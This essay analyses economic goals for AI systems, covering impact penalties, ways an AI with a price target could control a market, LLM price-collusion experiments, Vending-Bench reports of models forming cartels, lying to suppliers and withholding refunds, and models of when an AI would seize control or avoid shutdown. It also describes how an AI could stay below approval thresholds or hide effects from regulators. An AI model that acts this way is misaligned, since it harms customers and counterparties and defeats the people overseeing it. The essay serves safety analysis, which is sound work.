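With 50 switches, overseers who are right about each one 90% of the time can predict the lamp no better than a coin toss. An AI that is right about each one 99.9% of the time can predict the lamp with 95% accuracy. If the AI controls an additional switch, it can usually get the result it wants, but the lamp looks random to the overseers however the AI sets that switch. With 10,000 switches, the AI can only guess too. The participant used the model to argue that small actions rarely have predictable consequences. Critics replied that a single predictable case would be enough to cause trouble.

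A penalty based on the AI's own beliefs can still miss subtler effects. Suppose an AI tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on a rise or a fall in the price of wheat, then nudges the market so that its bet wins. Before the toss, the price is equally likely to rise or fall, just as it would be without the AI. A penalty that compares only the probabilities of different wheat prices is therefore zero, even though the AI wins every time. The AI would have to count the losses of the people on the other side of the bets if the list of variables included their wealth, but overseers would have to think of adding it.

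According to the answer on LessWrong, the designers could limit the AI's ability to model the consequences of its actions, but this would make it less useful. A trading AI that couldn't forecast beyond tomorrow would find it harder to steer next month's wheat price. But it would also be a poor adviser on what to plant, and might not notice that its trades were about to cause a shortage.

### Limits on prediction and steering

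In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so even large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only modestly. Suppose errors double every day and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches 100%. Overseers who start with an error of 0.1% can predict about ten days ahead. An AI whose measurements are a thousand times as precise can predict about 20 days ahead, and a millionfold improvement extends this to about 30. The AI's advantage is therefore limited, but it can still predict events between day 10 and day 20 that look like chance to the overseers.

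*Superintelligence is not omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no amount of intelligence removes this kind of limit. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Better measurements could extend that somewhat, but uncertainty at the scale of atoms would remain. A page by the same writers, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), describes a story where an AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling deadly nanofactories. They call such a plan ridiculous because the chain would pass through something unpredictable at several points.

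The argument applies less neatly to prices. AI Impacts thinks some chaos in markets is likely, but suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that people look for patterns and respond to them, which tends to make the patterns disappear. If an AI pushed up the price of wheat every Tuesday, other traders would soon start buying on Monday. This protects a market against obvious steering, but much less against a drift that takes 78 years to detect, and traders who thought they had found such a drift would have to wait a long time to profit from it.

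Steering also doesn't require a long forecast if the AI can keep correcting its course. *You can't predict a game of pinball*, another article on chaos, argues that even a superintelligence has limited skill at pinball because the ball's bounces are unpredictable. A critic in the comments pointed out that expert players do extremely well by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it along predictable ramps. The critic added that fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. A trading AI that adjusts its orders every second may therefore need only a crude forecast.

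But overseers can watch for the repeated corrections that steering a market would require. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post observed that influence over a chaotic system fades without continued intervention, and AI Impacts likewise says that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their inputs daily. A complete record of an AI's orders contains none of the market's noise, so thousands of small, well-timed trades might stand out in it long before their effect was visible in prices. Overseers could also limit how often the AI trades. If it can predict 20 days ahead and may place only one order a month, it can't steer the last third of the month. A monthly limit would be acceptable for a pension fund that rebalances once a year, but a firm that has to quote prices all day couldn't operate under it.

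### Small changes below the threshold

Overseers may ignore predicted effects below some threshold, because otherwise the AI would need approval for every purchase. Suppose it needs approval only for actions expected to move the index by more than 0.05% in a day. An AI that adds 0.02% a day never has to ask, yet it moves the index by 5% in a year. A running total of predicted effects would pass the threshold on the third day. But if the penalty also depends on that total, the AI again has a reason to undo old changes that people have since planned around.

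The AI can also spread its effects across many people. In a country whose households spend $20 trillion a year, a 0.1% rise in every price costs them $20 billion, but no single price changes enough to attract attention. A limit on the total cost would cover this case if overseers set it in dollars.

The effect of close calls is harder to judge when there are many of them. One breakfast that happens to decide an election may be harmless, but an AI that advised thousands of people and businesses would face many evenly balanced decisions. If it always favoured the option that suited its goal, the combined effect could be large, even if each decision could easily have gone the other way.

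Dividing the work between AIs can make the predicted effect almost disappear. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each of which would take over if the other failed. If they shared an order for ten million tonnes of steel, each would count its own effect on the price as almost zero because the other would buy the steel anyway, but together they might cause a shortage. An AI could even build a backup to get this result. Comparing both AIs with a world in which neither is running would reveal the effect, but overseers would first have to know that the two share a task, which is difficult if different companies own them.

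### When the news moves the price

An AI can move prices before it trades or does anything else, because investors react to the news that it exists. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, which cut its market value by almost $600 billion, as investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Economists measure such reactions with event studies, which compare a price change around an announcement with the change they would otherwise have expected. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about 1.5% that day. If Nvidia normally moved twice as much as the index, the wider market would account for 3 points of its fall and leave 14 unexplained. That is far outside the usual range, even for a share that typically moves by 3% a day. But the news about DeepSeek helped to lower the index too, so subtracting the market's movement removes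 part of the effect. DeepSeek had also released the model a week earlier, so an event study of the release date alone would have missed the crash.

Penalties based on predicted effects can also count the market's reaction to news as the AI's impact. Suppose investors believe that a company's shares will be worth 10% more if its new AI works, and think there is a 99.9% chance that it will start. The price then already includes a rise of 9.99%. If the AI starts, the price rises by another 0.01%, too little to notice. If the start-up signal fails and investors find out, the price falls by about 9.1%, back to its original level. The price is 10% higher if the AI starts than if it doesn't, and the penalty counts this difference as impact even though the AI has made no decisions.

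The sealed box that Armstrong and Levinstein propose would keep the price the same in both cases. A coherent message from the box would still reveal that the AI had started, so they suggest adding a substitute, such as a person or a chatbot, to send a message if the AI fails to start. This hides the start-up but doesn't remove the 9.99% rise, which came from the announcement. The penalty doesn't count this rise because it would occur whether or not the signal got through.

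*The mathematics of reduced impact* mostly sets aside the social effects of the AI's existence. It suggests that a commitment to run a million low-impact AIs might make the news about any one of them less important, though the problem would probably be worst for the first few. This commitment would reduce the effect of each run but not their combined effect, so it has the same weakness as a threshold that an AI can stay below.

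If designers tell the AI to ignore price changes caused by news about itself, it could move a market by publishing a forecast, leaking its own test results or letting a rumour spread, without counting the change as part of its impact. Penalising those changes instead would give the AI a reason to conceal what it has done, including from the regulators who are supposed to check its trades.

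## Meeting the number by controlling the market

An AI with a price target can defeat the target's purpose without hiding its trades, by taking control of the market and setting the price itself. In the forum thread where Q Home proposed one-cent paperclips, another member raised this objection and described several ways an AI could do it.

### Stopping the market at one cent

The critic first asked how the AI decides what a paperclip costs. One method is to value every clip at the most recent sale price, which accountants call marking to market. That price changes only when someone sells another clip, so an AI could wait until one sells for one cent, then end all trade, by force if necessary. The recorded price would stay at one cent forever, and the AI could turn the Earth into clips that each "cost" one cent. Q Home expected the goal to rule out human extinction, but causing extinction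 would be a way to achieve the goal by ending trade.

The critic added that closing the market would make planning easier for the AI. Suppose people buy 10 million clips a day at one cent, and each doubling of the supply lowers the price by 30%. Selling 80 million a day would lower the price to about 0.34 cents, so the AI has to limit production to keep the price at one cent. If it closes the market, the price stays frozen at one cent, so the AI can make as many clips as it likes without risking a crash and would also get a perfect score on a squared target.

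Q Home replied that designers could easily rule this out by requiring clips to have this value on an active market. A simple version would ignore any sale more than a day old and give the AI no credit on days without a price. This would prevent the AI from relying on a frozen price, but it would then need only one sale a day.

### Two survivors and a very large paperclip

The critic also told a joke about how small a market could be. The last two people on Earth find one of the AI's sensors and build a large, hollow habitat in the shape of a paperclip. In full view of the sensor, one sells it to the other for one cent. They then trade an ordinary paperclip for an IOU for an unimaginably large sum. At these prices, ordinary paperclips are far too expensive to count, and the one-cent paperclips are habitats that people can live in.

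Two people making one sale a day would satisfy the simple rule about recent prices, so the AI would not need anyone else. People can also steer what the AI builds through their trades, and each trade has much more influence in a market of two than in a market of millions. The AI would therefore have a strong reason to dictate what the survivors buy and sell.

Q Home gave only a general answer to the problems of manipulation, monopolies and tiny markets. To explain to an AI why monopolies are bad, designers would have to convey a complicated fact about economies. Q Home thought it would be easier to explain that an AI must not completely control its own reward system, and expected this principle to apply far beyond markets.

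### AI agents that trade with each other

The critic doubted that anyone could define an active market. Software already trades shares at high speed without a person approving each order. If such trading counts as activity, an AI could create two agents that sell one clip back and forth a million times a day at one cent. These would be wash trades, in which the same party is on both sides of the sale. The critic added that the AI could also design the exchange to accept only combinations of orders that leave the price unchanged. The market would then have many recent sales and no volatility, even though no people took part.

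Q Home answered that an AI able to reason about reward systems should be able to work out that taking full control of one is a hack. Q Home distinguished unexpected but welcome solutions, such as a cheaper way to bend wire, from solutions that are nonsensical because nobody could have asked for them, such as wash trading.

The critic still saw no real difference between the one-cent AI and the original paperclip maximiser, at least not without a lot more work. Markets, evolution and several machine learning methods share much of their mathematics, and programmers have built AI systems whose internal parts trade with each other. The critic asked whether such systems count as markets that could trade paperclips. Q Home replied that an AI that works like a market differs from an AI that looks for markets in the world and analyses their properties. The distinction is fair, but the goal would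 still need a definition of "market" that excludes the AI's own internal trading.

### Can designers forbid an AI to control its score?

People sometimes do ask for full control of a price, which is a problem for Q Home's rule. Hong Kong's monetary authority keeps the US dollar between 7.75 and 7.85 Hong Kong dollars by promising to buy and sell at those limits. A shop fully controls the prices on its labels. If an AI offered to buy or sell any number of clips at one cent, nobody would have a reason to trade at another price, and the person who asked for one-cent clips might be very happy with the result.

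To put the rule more precisely, let p(a, h) be the recorded price in cents when the AI follows plan a and everyone else makes choices h. The AI has full control if

p(a, h) = 1 for every possible h.

The wash trades give the AI full control, and so does the standing offer as long as the AI can afford to honour it. A ban on full control would forbid both. If designers want to allow the standing offer, they need another test to distinguish it from the wash trades.

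The ban is also easy to evade. An AI could give up full control by letting other people's choices move the price between 0.9999 and 1.0001 cents. Designers could require a wider range, such as 10%, but an AI that left only two people alive could let them move the price by that much. The designers would then have to specify how many people must have influence, and whether a choice counts if somebody made it under threat or after the AI had misled them. That would mean describing how much freedom people should have in a market, which is much of what the one-cent goal was supposed to let designers avoid.

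Even a perfect definition wouldn't give the AI a reason to follow it. An AI may understand that nobody wanted wash trades and still make them, because its utility function refers to the price, not to what people wanted. Q Home's inference helps only if the AI already cares about acting as its designers intended. If it reliably cared about this, the designers would have much less need to give it a goal stated in prices.

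Narrower versions of the rule are still useful. Operators can forbid an AI from holding accounts on both sides of a trade or editing the price database, and auditors can check whether it complied. But these are ordinary prohibitions, and any list of them will be incomplete.

### The tin price that collapsed in 1985

A price can also lose its meaning without fake trades. From 1956 to 1985, the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments of tin-producing and tin-consuming countries, tried to keep the price of tin within a band. In the early 1980s the band ran from 29.15 to 37.89 Malaysian ringgit a kilogram, about 13% either side of its midpoint. The council's manager bought tin when the price was near the floor and sold it when it was near the ceiling. Producing members also restricted their exports, eventually by almost 40%.

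The high price encouraged mines outside the agreement to expand. Brazil, not a member, roughly tripled its output between 1981 and 1985. The manager had to buy more and more tin to support the price, partly with borrowed money and promises to pay later.

On 24 October 1985 the council announced that it could not pay its debts of about £900 million. Tin had last traded on the London Metal Exchange at around £8,140 a tonne. The exchange suspended trading in tin until 1989. In 1986, dealers elsewhere were selling tin for about half the old price, and mines closed from Bolivia to Cornwall.

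An observer who looked only at the price would have seen little wrong until shortly before the collapse. The manager bought real metal from independent sellers, in large volumes and at published prices. An AI with a one-cent target could do the same with clips. Suppose that at one cent, factories make 10 million clips a day but people want only 7 million. The AI would have to buy the other 3 million, which would cost $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year.

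An AI with more money than the Tin Council could support a price for longer, which would give more factories time to become dependent on that price. It would also have a reason to stop outside producers from expanding the way Brazil's mines did. The council had no power over those mines, but a very capable AI might have power over such producers.

### Independent buyers, minimum volume and several data sources

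Designers could count only sales to independent buyers, meaning people or firms that the AI doesn't own or control. This would exclude simple wash trades if auditors could trace who owned each account. Buyers whom the AI pays would be harder to exclude. If people think a clip is worth only half a cent, the AI could charge them one cent and take half a cent off the price of their next pen. The sale would still be recorded as an independent buyer paying one cent. Auditors could subtract these discounts if they found them, but the AI could also offer favours that have no obvious price.

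A minimum volume makes it harder to replace a large market with a tiny one, but it does little against wash trading if trading is cheap. A million clips at one cent each are worth $10,000, so an exchange that charged 1% would collect only $100 on a million fake sales. Counting each clip only once would force the AI to produce a million clips a day, although it could still send them to a warehouse it secretly controlled. A minimum number of different buyers would be more useful than a minimum number of sales, because the market could then survive only if there were at least a million customers.

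The method of collecting prices matters as much as the number of sales. Suppose 10,000 shops each sell 1,000 clips a day, normally at 1.5 cents per clip, and statisticians check the same 50 shops each month. An AI could pay those 50 shops half a cent per clip to lower their price to one cent. This would cost $250 a day, compared with $50,000 a day for all the shops. If the statisticians chose the shops at random and kept the choice secret, the AI could not use the cheaper option unless it found out which shops they had chosen.

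Using several data sources gives some protection against false records. If an AI has a 10% chance of corrupting each of five independent sources, and the designers use the median of the five prices, the AI has to corrupt at least three, which it has about a 0.9% chance of doing. But if all five sources buy their data from the same company, corrupting that company is enough, and the chance returns to 10%. The sources must also have no stake in the result. LIBOR, an interest rate that banks used to price loans, was an average of figures submitted by a panel of banks, with the highest and lowest removed. In 2012 regulators fined Barclays because its traders had asked colleagues to submit figures that would benefit the traders' own positions.

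These safeguards would not have protected the tin market, because its records were accurate. A limit on the AI's share of trade would help more. If the AI could buy no more than 5% of the 10 million clips that factories make each day, it could absorb only 500,000 of the 3 million that nobody wants, and the price would fall. The limit would have to cover every firm the AI controls, including firms that look separate. It would still fail if sellers with no common owner held the price in place without an agreement, as language models have already done in experiments.

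### Language models that avoid price wars

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for two competing firms. They were looking for autonomous algorithmic collusion, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines as prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without any human design to collude.

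Each firm had its own agent, instructed to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not communicate. At the end of each period, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit, and it could leave notes for its next turn. Nobody told the agents how demand worked or that the competitor was also an AI. In the simplest version, each unit cost 1 to make, and firm 1 sold

q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

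units when the two prices were p₁ and p₂. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. The formula gives these results:

| Prices | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 47.1 each | 22.3 each |
| Both charge what a monopolist owning both would charge, 1.92 | 36.5 each | 33.7 each |
| One cuts its price to 1.66, the other stays at 1.92 | 62.2 and 21.7 | 41.2 and 20.1 |

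When both firms charge the monopoly price, either can earn 7.5 more in one period by cutting its price to 1.66. But if its competitor then starts a price war and both charge 1.47 in the next period, the firm earns 41.2 + 22.3 = 63.5 over the two periods, compared with about 67 if it had left its price alone. Firms that expect a price war may therefore keep their prices high without any agreement.

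Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 with two sets of instructions, in 21 runs of 300 periods each. One set repeatedly told the agent not to undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Neither set suggested collusion, but prices ended above the competitive level with both. Prices were much higher with the first set, and profits were close to a monopolist's. On average, the agents responded to a competitor's price cut by lowering their own prices, and this response gradually faded over several periods.

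To test whether worries about price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the plans alone, since an agent's stated reasons may not affect what it does. However, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars, so other causes probably matter too. The researchers call the concern a contributing factor.

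The main runs date from December 2023 and January 2024, but a later check with GPT-5.2 gave similar results, as did versions with random noise and unequal firms. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found related behaviour when agents chose how much of several goods to sell instead of what to charge. The agents divided the market between them. Both experiments are simplified, with no real customers and no competition authority.

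They are still directly relevant to market control. When both firms charge 1.92, all the buyers are independent, the firms make 73 sales per period, and every data source would show the same price, which is about 31% above the competitive level. The agents had a reason to raise prices because their goal was profit. An AI with a one-cent target wouldn't have that reason, but it could use the same threat of retaliation to keep other sellers at one cent.

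### Project Vend and real vending machines

Some experiments with money goals show only that an AI ran a business badly. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claude could research suppliers, set prices, manage stock and deal with customers. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase was unprofitable because mistakes accumulated and customers took advantage of discounts. A news report carried by Radio Royal says the model was so prone to hallucinations, or confident false statements, that it promised to meet people in person.

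The shop did better in a second phase, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people at Andon Labs could do physical work for a fee. We can't tell from sales figures whether an agent manipulated anyone. The losses in Project Vend suggest incompetence rather than control of the market, since the agent gave away discounts.

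### Cartels and lies in Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which later models do much better. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers ask for refunds. The model is told that it will be judged solely on its bank balance at the end of the year.

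In a separate Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score. The table combines solo scores from September 2026 with Andon Labs' reports on each model's conduct, mostly from *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance in solo runs | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
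| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | No collusion; lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | No collusion; lied to suppliers and competitors, hid duplicate deliveries |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times; lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

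The balances measure business skill but don't show how a model earned the money. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did so without lying, so dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since each average comes from five or six runs and Opus 5's has a margin of about $2,100 either way. The scores in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* aren't an independent check, because the research organisation takes them from Andon Labs' own leaderboard.

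The cartels are the closest parallel to an AI that controls a market. Inc. Russia describes games in which Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle wholesale, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 too. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

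Opus 5 went beyond fixing prices. It began selling goods wholesale to its competitors, offered them discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. A safeguard that required independent sellers might not catch this, because the competitors still owned their machines. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar plan by Claude Fable 5 to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then dictate its prices. In other business simulations inside the company, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

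These agreements were often unstable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. That may limit the harm to customers, since prices usually fall when a cartel breaks up. This is less reassuring if a single AI controls all the sellers, because there would be no other party to break an agreement.

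The lies to suppliers are a different kind of manipulation, because they can lower an agent's costs but don't give it control over what customers pay. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. This matters because models often misremember prices, which is poor performance rather than lying.

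Refunds affect the balance more directly. Across six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds and deliberately ignored requests from customers it owed. If a shop's sales figures counted those purchases at full price, they would overstate what satisfied customers had been willing to pay.

Opus 5 also provides a rough test of Q Home's hope that an AI will recognise a forbidden solution. It once noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but recognising the problem did not stop it from later proposing similar arrangements, such as dividing up products or setting minimum prices. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, so a newer model with much the same goal can behave quite differently.

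The comparison between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 is limited because they faced different competitors. Opus 5.5 played only four Arena games, against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded, while Opus 5 faced a competitor that itself proposed a cartel. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 in solo runs, but refusing to join cartels can't explain that difference, because those runs had no competitors. Behaviour has also not improved steadily from one release to the next. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* lists attempted price coordination and false claims to suppliers and a customer. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 then returned to forming them often.

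The models in the games with Opus 5 knew that they were in a simulation. The researchers acknowledged this and said the benchmark provides individual observations more than a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argued that the results still matter because people can generally tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models reliably can. The models also had little reason to expect punishment in the game. They could report each other to the management, which accepted every complaint but never acted on one.

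## Setting the period over which the goal counts

An economic goal needs a horizon, the period over which outcomes count towards the AI's score. A short horizon gives an AI little reason to attempt a takeover that would take years to raise its score, but also little reason to avoid damage that appears later. Vending-Bench, for example, scores each model by its bank balance at the end of a simulated year, so a customer who stops using the machine a day later does not affect the score.

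### One date, a fixed period or for ever

The simplest choice is to measure the quantity once, such as the price of a clip at noon on 31 December. The AI then needs to control the market only for a moment and can ignore the price for the rest of the year. Currency traders at several large banks exploited a similar weakness in a benchmark that used trades from a single minute each afternoon. In November 2014 the British regulator fined five banks £1.1 billion for failing to stop such practices, and in 2015 the benchmark's operator lengthened the window to five minutes.

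Averaging over a fixed period makes brief manipulation less useful if the designers average a daily score, such as the squared gap between the price and one cent, instead of the price itself. If they average the price, clips could cost 0.5 cents for six months and 1.5 cents for the next six, and the average would be exactly one cent even though no clip ever sold for that. With either method, the AI still ignores everything after the period ends. Given a five-year goal, it would save money by neglecting a power line that will fail in the sixth year, and it wouldn't plant a forest that will produce timber in the thirtieth year.

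A goal that runs forever counts the power line and the forest. It also gives the AI a reason to secure the future, because anything that might stop it in ten or a hundred years could lower its score. Without discounting, such a goal may not rank the AI's plans, since one point a year and two points a year both add up to infinity.

Designers can keep the total finite with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a result once for each year it lies in the future. If γ = 0.9, a point ten years away counts as 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 points today, and one point a year forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. The unit of time matters, because a factor of 0.99 a year leaves 90% of a point's value after ten years, while 0.99 a day leaves less than 3% after one year.

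### When seizing control pays

A hypothetical AI can score 1 point a year by trading honestly. If it tries to seize control of the market instead, it scores nothing for three years. After that, it scores 3 points a year with probability 0.5, and nothing otherwise.

Over T years, honest trade yields T points and seizure yields an average of 0.5 × 3 × (T − 3) = 1.5(T − 3). Seizure is better if 1.5T − 4.5 > T, or T > 9 years. If the goal runs forever with a discount factor of γ, honest trade yields 1/(1 − γ) and seizure yields an average of 1.5γ³/(1 − γ). Seizure is better if γ³ > 2/3, or γ > 0.874.

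The yearly score can also be capped at 1, which the AI earns if it hits its target. Honest trade hits the target with probability 0.9 each year. Seizure succeeds with probability 0.95 and, if it succeeds, hits the target with probability 0.999 each year after the same three-year wait, for an expected 0.95 × 0.999 = 0.949 points a year. Over T years, seizure is better if 0.949(T − 3) > 0.9T, which means T must be more than about 58 years. Over an endless period, seizure is better if γ³ > 0.9/0.949, or γ > 0.982.

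| How the goal counts | Seizure wins without a cap if | Seizure wins with a cap if |
|---|---|---|
| Reading on one date | The date is more than 3 years away | The date is more than 3 years away |
| Average over a fixed period | The period exceeds 9 years | The period exceeds about 58 years |
| For ever, with discounting | γ exceeds 0.874 | γ exceeds 0.982 |

Measuring on a single date is the worst choice here because the three lean years don't lower the AI's score. Even the cap doesn't help, since an expected score of 0.949 on the chosen day is still higher than 0.9.

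The two columns differ in more than the cap, because the capped AI also has a higher chance of success. With a 50% chance, a capped AI would never seize control, because 0.5 × 0.999 is less than 0.9. With a 95% chance, an uncapped AI would seize control over any period longer than 4.6 years, and the cap raises that threshold to 58 years. Ordinary commercial discounting falls between the two thresholds for γ. At a discount rate of 8% a year, γ is 0.926, so the uncapped AI seizes control and the capped one trades honestly.

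These thresholds depend on how fast the AI could take over. In the example, a goal is safe only if its period is less than three times as long as the takeover if the goal is uncapped, or about 19 times as long if it is capped. If a more capable AI needed one month to take over instead of three years, the thresholds would fall to 3 months and about 19 months. A one-year capped goal would fail against any AI that could take over in less than about 19 days. Capping the goal or shortening its period weakens the incentive to seize control but doesn't eliminate it.

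Combining them with an impact penalty helps more. Over 100 years, the capped AI gains only about 2 points from a takeover, so a 3-point penalty would deter it, but not the uncapped AI, which gains 45.5 points. The penalty can, and usually should, cover a longer period than the goal. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI comparing its plan with inaction over a limited period will miss any harm that arrives later. Designers could score clip sales for one year but count predicted damage over 50. Heavy discounting would undo this, since at γ = 0.874 a loss of 1,000 points in 50 years counts as only about 1 point today.

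### Avoiding shutdown as a motive

In the example, the AI seizes control to score more. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that would score the same each step before and after a takeover, but wants to remove a fixed chance p per step that people will shut it down. A takeover costs it one step's score plus an extra cost C. If C is zero, the takeover pays when

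γ > (1 − √p)/(1 − p),

which simplifies to γ > 1/(1 + √p). With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, the threshold is 0.909.

A patient AI will give up a lot of score to take over. At γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, it would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth. At γ = 0.9 and p = 10%, it would give up at most 3.74. At γ = 0.5, it wouldn't take over even if it had to give up no score and faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that good behaviour doesn't reduce the chance of shutdown, both of which favour taking over.

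According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), people defend the wider claim that building safe AI will be hard by arguing that it is difficult to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Goals with short horizons are an obvious candidate, at least if a takeover is slow, so this argument depends heavily on whether such goals are useful enough.

Whether the end date is fixed also matters. With an uncapped ten-year goal, seizure is worth 10.5 points at the start and honest trade is worth 10. After a year of honest trade, nine years remain and seizure has lost its advantage. If the designers extend the goal by a year every January, the AI always has ten years ahead of it, and seizure never loses its advantage.

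### Why a short horizon can encourage gambling

A short horizon makes some kinds of recklessness more attractive. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that can keep working only while their resources last. Such an agent can seek risk over a short horizon but be neutral or averse to risk over a long one. If the people it works for care about a longer period than it does, it may take risks they would reject.

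For example, suppose an AI runs a clip factory and chooses between two plans each year. The safe plan earns 1 point. The risky plan earns 1.5 points but has a 10% chance of bankrupting the factory before it earns anything that year. With one year left, the risky plan is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 points on average, so the AI chooses it. With many years left, the AI chooses the safe plan because bankruptcy would lose too much future income. It switches to the risky plan when three years remain, and the factory then has a 27% chance of going bankrupt by the end. An AI with a thirty-year horizon therefore follows the safe plan for the first 27 years, while one with a three-year horizon takes the risk from the start.

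Designers could remove this incentive by giving the AI credit for the factory's condition at the end, for example by adding an estimate of its resale value. But the AI could then gain by inflating the estimate, and a buyer's valuation depends on profits expected long after the goal's period is supposed to end.

Companies face a similar problem when they set executive pay. According to FCLTGlobal's *The Risk of Rewards*, pay plans for chief executives in a worldwide share index last 1.7 years on average. FCLTGlobal favours longer-term pay, but concedes that the case for its effect on executives and companies is based more on theory than on evidence. AI designers therefore can't take a proven time period from corporate practice.

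### Late figures, revisions and slow investment

A short horizon suits a quantity that responds quickly to what the AI does and that people can measure quickly. Most economic aggregates respond slowly and take time to measure. The US government, for example, publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it in each of the next two months, again in annual updates, and more thoroughly about every five years.

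The revisions can be large. In January 2009 American statisticians estimated that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. By July 2011 their estimate was 8.9%. A tiny revision can matter just as much if the goal has a threshold. Britain appeared to have entered a second recession in early 2012, but in June 2013 statisticians changed one quarter's figure from a fall of 0.1% to no change, which meant there had been no second recession. An AI whose task was to prevent a recession would have been judged to have failed for a year, until the revision reversed that judgment.

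Statisticians usually publish consumer price figures within a few weeks. But during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, American statisticians couldn't collect October's prices, and they never published an overall index for that month.

Designers must therefore decide which version of a figure counts. If they use the first estimate, the AI can gain from anything that improves the early data, such as persuading firms to report good news sooner, even if later revisions cancel the improvement. Using a settled figure lengthens the AI's effective horizon. If the goal covers GDP in 2027 but the designers score it on figures published in 2030, the AI has an incentive to influence the statisticians for three years after the period ends, for the same reason that a band target rewards a little extra certainty.

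Investment adds a longer delay. Imagine a steelworks that costs $1 billion a year for three years and then returns $1 billion a year. It breaks even at the end of the sixth year, so an AI that maximises profit over five years would never build it. An AI that maximises GDP over the same period would have reason to build it even if it never produced usable steel, because construction counts towards GDP straight away. Policy works slowly too. Central bankers commonly expect a change in interest rates to take up to two years to have its full effect on inflation.

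Exchange prices avoid much of this delay because they are available immediately and reflect what traders expect. If investors expect the steelworks to be profitable, the company's shares may rise on the day it announces the plan. A goal based on a share price can therefore reward some long-term investment within a short period. But the price includes only the effects that investors foresee and that fall on the company's owners, so it would leave out the harm from poisoning a river if nobody could sue.

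### Letting an overseer judge the long term

Another approach is to give the AI a very short horizon and let somebody else judge the later effects. One version, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions its designers wouldn't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the reward for its next action plus the discounted rewards expected afterwards. MONA sets the second part to zero. In its place, an overseer adds an approval score for how useful the action looks for the future:

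score = immediate reward + approval.

An AI that proposes a steelworks would get its approval when it makes the proposal, based on the overseer's forecast. The steelworks' actual earnings must not enter the training score, so training would not have to wait for late and revised statistics.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. Training with MONA produced better code, though the measured reward was lower.

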